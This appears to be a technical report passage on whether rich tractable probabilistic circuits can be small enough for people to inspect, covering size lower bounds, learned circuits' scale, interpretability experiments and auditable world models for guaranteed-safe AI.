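Consider a model of 900 binary variables on a 30 × 30 grid, which has 1,740 edges. We start from the uniform distribution, multiply the weight of a state by 1.000001 for every edge whose ends are both 1, and then normalise. The treewidth is still 30, so the standard estimate for the compiled circuit is about 966 billion nodes. But the total variation distance from the uniform distribution is less than 0.002, so it would take at least hundreds of observations to tell the two apart reliably. A circuit for the uniform distribution needs only one small sum per variable and a product. An algorithm that learns circuits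 directly from data could choose that circuit without compiling the grid.

Choosing another model doesn't always give a small circuit. For the linear codes in the section on approximation, no small monotone circuit comes close to the uniform distribution over the code.

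## Whether a rich tractable model must be too large to inspect

A model that answers questions exactly would be more useful still if people could check what it assumes about the world. One argument holds that for any realistic model this is hopeless. It has four premises:

1. A rich world contains distributions that are hard for the class of circuits that models it.
2. No small circuit approximates these distributions well enough.
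3. The resulting circuit is larger than a person can read.
4. Inspecting a model means reading its circuit.

The lower bounds in this report bear only on the claims about hardness and approximation. They do not establish how much people can read or whether they need to read the circuit.

### How a hard part makes the whole model large

A lower bound concerns one distribution, but a model of a rich world covers more than that. To apply the bound to that model, we have to show that adding variables to a hard distribution can't make it easier to represent.

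Conditioning on variables or summing them out doesn't make a smooth and decomposable circuit larger. To condition on Xᵢ = 1, we replace the leaf xᵢ with the constant 1 and ¬xᵢ with 0. To sum Xᵢ out, we replace both with 1. Either operation leaves the graph the same and removes Xᵢ from every scope, so the children of each product still have disjoint scopes and the children of each sum still have equal ones. We can therefore repeat this for any number of variables, and a circuit of size s over a million variables will still have size s.

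The result is a circuit of size at most s that computes the distribution of any group of variables in any context, with its output correct up to a constant factor. The whole model must therefore be at least as large as the smallest circuit for its hardest part. The rule also holds for structured circuits, since the remaining variables keep their vtree. Zhao and colleagues use the conditioning part of the rule in their proof about selector bits. A circuit that isn't smooth must first be made smooth, which can square its size.

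The linear codes from the section on approximation show how strong this rule can be. Suppose that 3,000 of the million variables are, in a single context, uniform over a code with 30 suitable parity equations. If each node has two children, a smooth, decomposable and monotone circuit for the whole model then needs at least 2²⁸ nodes, or about 268 million. Adding variables for hidden causes doesn't allow a smaller circuit, because we could sum them out and get an equally small circuit for the code.

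The rule also covers approximate models, but it weakens in rare contexts. If a model is within total variation distance ε of the true distribution, summing out variables can't increase the error, and conditioning on a context of probability p can increase it to at most ε/p. A model within 0.001 of the truth is within 0.1 in a context that occurs one time in 100. At that error, the code still needs the 188 million nodes calculated earlier. If the context occurs only one time in 1,000, the bound disappears, because the model can get that context completely wrong and still be within 0.001 overall.

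### Why summing out fails for deterministic circuits

Conditioning keeps a circuit deterministic. If, for every input, at most one child of each sum is non-zero, the same is true for the inputs that remain after we fix a variable. Summing out a variable can destroy determinism, as it did for the naive Bayes models in the section on determinism.

Adding one bit b to Sauerhoff's two tests shows how much this matters. Let the function be 1 if b = 1 and the n × n matrix passes the row test, or if b = 0 and it passes the column test. Each test has a small OBDD, so branching on b gives a deterministic circuit of size O(n²). Summing out b gives the number of tests the matrix passes. By Leland and Choi's theorem, a deterministic and decomposable circuit needs 2^Ω(n) nodes even to approximate the corresponding distribution.

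So a small deterministic model can have a marginal that is hard for deterministic circuits. To prove that a deterministic model is large, we have to fix every variable outside the hard part instead of summing it out. Including the hidden cause b as a variable makes the deterministic circuit exponentially smaller. It also makes the circuit easier to explain, because the value of b shows which test applies.

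### Whether real data contain hard parts

The transfer rule needs a hard part, and most of the known ones come from mathematics, such as spanning trees of complete graphs. Digital data are a more realistic source. Discs, radio links and QR codes use error-correcting codes, many of which are linear, so a model of the raw bits would have to represent their parity equations. Whether the lower bound applies to a particular code depends on how many of its equations stay independent when restricted to a third of the bits. A model of the decoded messages could leave out the equations.

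For data without such equations, we can measure how strongly two groups of variables depend on each other by their mutual information, which is the average number of bits that one group reveals about the other. Shao and Liu (2026) point out in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* that a mixture of k terms can represent at most log₂ k bits of mutual information between the groups if they are independent within each term.

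A similar limit applies to approximations. Suppose the model is a weighted sum of k terms, each a distribution over x times a distribution over y. For any y, each of the k distributions over y assigns it a probability of at most k times their average, B(y). The model's probability for (x, y) is therefore at most k · Q(x) · B(y), where Q(x) is the model's marginal over x. So the model's average log-likelihood on the data is at most log₂ k bits higher than that of the independent model Q(x) · B(y). If x and y have I bits of mutual information in the data, the true distribution's average log-likelihood is at least I bits higher than any independent model's. The KL divergence from the data to the model is therefore at least I − log₂ k bits.

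Shao and Liu measured mutual information on 16 × 16 crops from ImageNet32, a collection of small photographs. Each crop has 768 variables, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Their circuits are hidden Chow-Liu trees, which work like hidden Markov models but connect the hidden variables in a tree instead of a line. They trained circuits with h states per hidden variable, for h between 16 and 2,048.

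They compared the circuits with the data across 563 splits of the variables. To estimate the dependence in the data, they trained neural networks to take one part of an image and pick out the other part from 4,096 candidates. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information, but the bound can't exceed log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits.

| Average over the splits | Bits |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for the data | 8.37 |
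| Learned by the circuit with h = 2,048 | 3.62 |
| Most that 2,048 states can represent | 11 |

A dependence of 8.37 bits requires only about 330 terms, and 12 bits requires only 4,096. These figures leave open whether photographs contain a hard part, because the true dependence may be far above 12 bits. At 40 bits, an exact circuit would need about a trillion terms at that split. That lower bound would apply only to circuits that split the variables in the same way throughout.

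The trained circuits fell short for another reason. At every split, they had room for 11 bits of dependence but used less than half of it. Doubling the number of states raised the amount used by only 0.23 bits on average. Better training recovered some of the loss without making the circuit larger. With 512 states, choosing a better tree and better starting weights raised the average log-likelihood by 8.66 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Doubling the states to 1,024 without these changes raised it by 12.70 nats, but roughly quadrupled the number of weights between hidden states.

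These circuits are also much rougher approximations than the theorems on small errors require. The same choices improved the circuit with 1,024 states by 11.62 nats, so the KL divergence of the unimproved version must have been at least about that large. A divergence that large doesn't guarantee a total variation distance small enough for the constant-error bounds to apply, so those bounds don't show that a model of this quality has to be large.

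### How large learned circuits already are

A circuit can be too long to read even if no part of it is hard to understand. With 100,000 variables, a circuit of linear size has at least 100,000 nodes, and one of quadratic size has about 10¹⁰. A reader who spends ten seconds on each node and works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about seven weeks for the smaller circuit and about 14,000 years for the larger one.

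Learned circuits are already far too large to read this way. Shao and Liu don't report the total size of their largest circuit, but the architecture they describe implies about 3.9 million nodes and 3.2 billion weights and leaf probabilities. Reading the numbers at the same pace would take more than 4,000 years.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, trained circuits with many more hidden states. An ordinary hidden Markov model with h states has a table of h² transition probabilities. They replaced this table with two sparse layers that together have about 2h^(3/2) entries. The sparsity pattern comes from multiplying two smaller circuits, which copies their weights, and the copies can then change independently.

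Their largest text model has 524,288 hidden states and performs about 805 million operations per character. This implies about 805 million transition weights, whereas a full transition table would have 275 billion. Written out as a circuit for 256 characters, the model has about 205 billion edges, but every step reuses the same weights.

Zhang and colleagues compared their circuits with neural models on text and images. Lower scores are better, and the figures for the text diffusion models are upper bounds.

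| Data and measure | Zhang and colleagues' circuit | Neural models |
|---|---|---|
| text8, bits per character | 1.58 | D3PM 1.61, SEDD 1.47 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 190.3 | D3PM 137.9, SEDD 40.2 |
| ImageNet32, bits per dimension | 4.62 | RealNVP 4.28, VDM 3.72 |
| ImageNet64, bits per dimension | 4.33 | RealNVP 3.98, VDM 3.40 |

The circuit comes close to the better neural model only on text8, whose vocabulary is 26 letters and a space. Increasing the number of hidden states from 4,096 to 524,288 lowered its score there from 2.04 to 1.58, but the last doubling accounted for only about 0.03 of that drop and tripled the work per character.

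The image results also show that a circuit can be improved without adding states. The image circuits in the table have up to 16,384 hidden states and model patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Shao and Liu reached 4.64 on ImageNet32 with only 512 states by modelling patches four times as large. The two groups trained their circuits differently, so patch size may not fully explain the result.

Small language models have the same problem. The smallest hidden Markov model that Zhao and colleagues trained on the Penn Treebank and WikiText has only eight hidden states but 400,000 weights, because each state needs a separate probability for each of 50,257 tokens.

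Current circuits that represent rich models are too large for people to read, and no lower bound is needed to show this. Large neural networks are also too large to read, so the problem isn't specific to tractable models. Node count is also a poor measure of how hard a model is to understand. A model of 100,000 independent coin tosses has more than 100,000 nodes, but a reader only has to understand one toss to understand them all.

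### How readers cope with larger models

In experiments, people have had difficulty with models far smaller than learned circuits. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed 1,250 people a linear model that predicted apartment prices in New York. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. After some practice, participants guessed what the model would predict for new apartments.

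People guessed best when the model had two features and they could see the weights. But seeing the weights made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. A readable model may therefore still not help people find its errors.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues asked people to work out what a set of logical rules recommended, to check a recommendation, and to say whether changing an input would alter it. More complex rules took longer to use, and new intermediate concepts slowed people down the most. This matters for circuits because people usually make a large one manageable by naming its parts, and each name is a new concept to learn.

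All of these models fit on a screen. The experiments are good evidence that size and complexity make a model harder to inspect, but they can't show how much an expert with software and several months could learn about a circuit with a million nodes.

### Inspecting a model without reading all of it

There are several ways to inspect a circuit without reading every node.

One way to inspect a large model is to query it. For example, a program can use a circuit that models a chemical plant to compute the exact probability that a tank overflows after a valve closes. This calculation includes every combination of events in the model, including rare ones that testing individual scenarios could miss.

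Querying a model can't entirely replace inspecting it. With 100 binary variables, each 0, 1 or unknown, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible marginals, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and somebody has to know which ones matter. The answers also describe only the model, so a probability of overflow that is exact for the model can still be wrong for the plant.

Another way to inspect a large circuit is to read only the part that matters in one context. The circuit for shifted equality on 90-bit strings has 24,765 nodes. Fixing the shift leaves 631, which form 90 small factors and one product. Learned circuits may allow something similar. Zhang and colleagues could ignore up to 90% of the hidden states in one of their models during a pass without a significant loss of accuracy. In one of Shao and Liu's circuits, a hidden variable had 256 states, but given a typical image, it was about as uncertain as a choice between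 two or three equally likely states. We may need only a small part of a circuit to explain how it treats one image, but another image can involve a different part.

People can also read the description from which a compiler built the circuit. For the camera problem on a 30 × 30 grid, the description is a single rule applied to each of 1,740 streets, while the row-by-row method passes through about 2.2 billion memory states. The spanning-tree distribution takes one sentence to define, but every monotone circuit for it is exponentially large. A readable description can therefore be short even when the circuit must be large. Inspecting the description is enough if the compiler is correct, but a circuit learned directly from data has no such description.

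In *Sum–product graphical models*, Desana and Schnörr (2019) propose a form between graphical models and sum-product networks. They describe a sum-product network as "much harder to read and interpret" than a graphical model, because its graph shows the steps of a calculation instead of the dependencies between variables. In one of their examples, B and D depend on A, and C depends on B. The graphical model has four nodes and three arrows. If the variables are binary, the corresponding sum-product network has 19 nodes, and a reader has to work out the dependencies from them.

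Graphical models lose this advantage when the dependencies change with the context. In another example, B, C and D are independent given A if Z = 0, but form a chain if Z = 1. An ordinary graphical model has to put all five variables into one table. A sum-product network can represent the two cases separately and share what they have in common, but the result is even harder to read.

Desana and Schnörr's sum-product graphical models have nodes for variables as well as for sums and products. The graph for this example shows the two patterns of dependence, with the value of Z determining which one applies, and any part they share appears only once. A program can convert the graph into an ordinary sum-product network for inference, with computation at most quadratic in the size of the graph. When Desana and Schnörr learned such models from 20 datasets and compared them with eight other methods,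 their models got the best result on five. This is some evidence that a more readable form needn't fit the data much worse. Their argument that the models are readable relies on worked examples like this one, which are far smaller than a model of a rich world.

### Whether a smaller circuit is easier to read

When a restriction such as determinism makes a circuit exponentially larger, dropping it can sometimes make the circuit easier to understand. For example, Sauerhoff's function has a small DNNF with a simple form, "the matrix passes the row test or the column test", while every deterministic circuit for it is exponentially large.

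In other cases, a restriction makes the circuit easier to interpret. In a deterministic circuit, the reader can follow a single set of choices for any given state instead of adding up many overlapping contributions. Every node in a monotone circuit is a distribution over its own scope, but it may not be if subtraction is allowed. For example, x₁¬x₂ + ¬x₁x₂ lists the two cases in which exactly one variable is 1, while the reader needs some arithmetic to interpret the equivalent x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

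Sharing has a similar effect. For the parity of 32 bits, the circuit with shared nodes has 247 nodes and the equivalent tree has 2,047. But each node in the tree has only one parent, so a reader can study a branch without checking where else it is used. Which version is easier to understand probably depends on whether the shared part has a simple meaning, such as "the first 16 bits contain an even number of 1s". The succinctness theorems don't measure this.

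### World models that people can audit

The question matters for proposals to make AI systems safe by checking them against an explicit model of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems with three components: a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof or a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. One option they describe is a probabilistic causal model, perhaps built with the help of machine learning, that human experts audit in full.

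The lower bounds don't rule out a rich tractable model that people can inspect. Experts could audit a causal model written in a readable language, while a verifier uses a much larger circuit compiled from it. The model also only needs to cover what matters for the specification, such as one chemical plant. The transfer rule is an obstacle if the relevant part of the world contains a hard distribution and the verifier needs exact marginals from a circuit of a restricted class. The verifier could then use other methods, such as bounding the probability of a failure, but it would no longer get exact answers in one pass.

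1a3orn's LessWrong post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) argues that capable alternatives to neural networks would probably be no easier to understand. Matrices at least have a simple and uniform structure, so a tool that works on one part of a network may work on the rest. Circuits with billions of weights give this argument some support. Zhang and colleagues' models also consist mostly of large matrices, although these matrices contain probabilities and the models allow exact marginals.

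Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, raises a different problem. He expects a capable system to learn an enormous world model whose entries have no labels. It would be hard to tell what any entry stood for, even if the entries and their connections were explicit.

Learned circuits already have this problem. Exchanging two hidden states, along with all their weights, leaves the distribution unchanged, so the data can't determine what "state 17" means. Shao and Liu also found that a state's role can change during training. For one hidden variable, they recorded which of 256 states each image was most strongly assigned to. This state was the same after 50 and 400 updates for 23% of the images, and the same after 400 and 800 updates for 48%. Clearer assignments were more stable. Among the fifth of images with the clearest assignments after 400 updates, 86% kept the same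 state.

One possible remedy is to give the states a meaning before training starts. In a method called latent variable distillation, a neural network extracts features from the images, and an algorithm groups similar features into clusters, one for each hidden state. A person could look at examples from a cluster and try to name it. Shao and Liu compared this method with random starting weights for circuits with 16 to 1,024 states. Random weights gave a better final fit at five of the seven sizes, but the difference was small, never more than 3.65 nats per image. The comparison measured only how well the circuits fit the data, not whether the states still matched their clusters after training.
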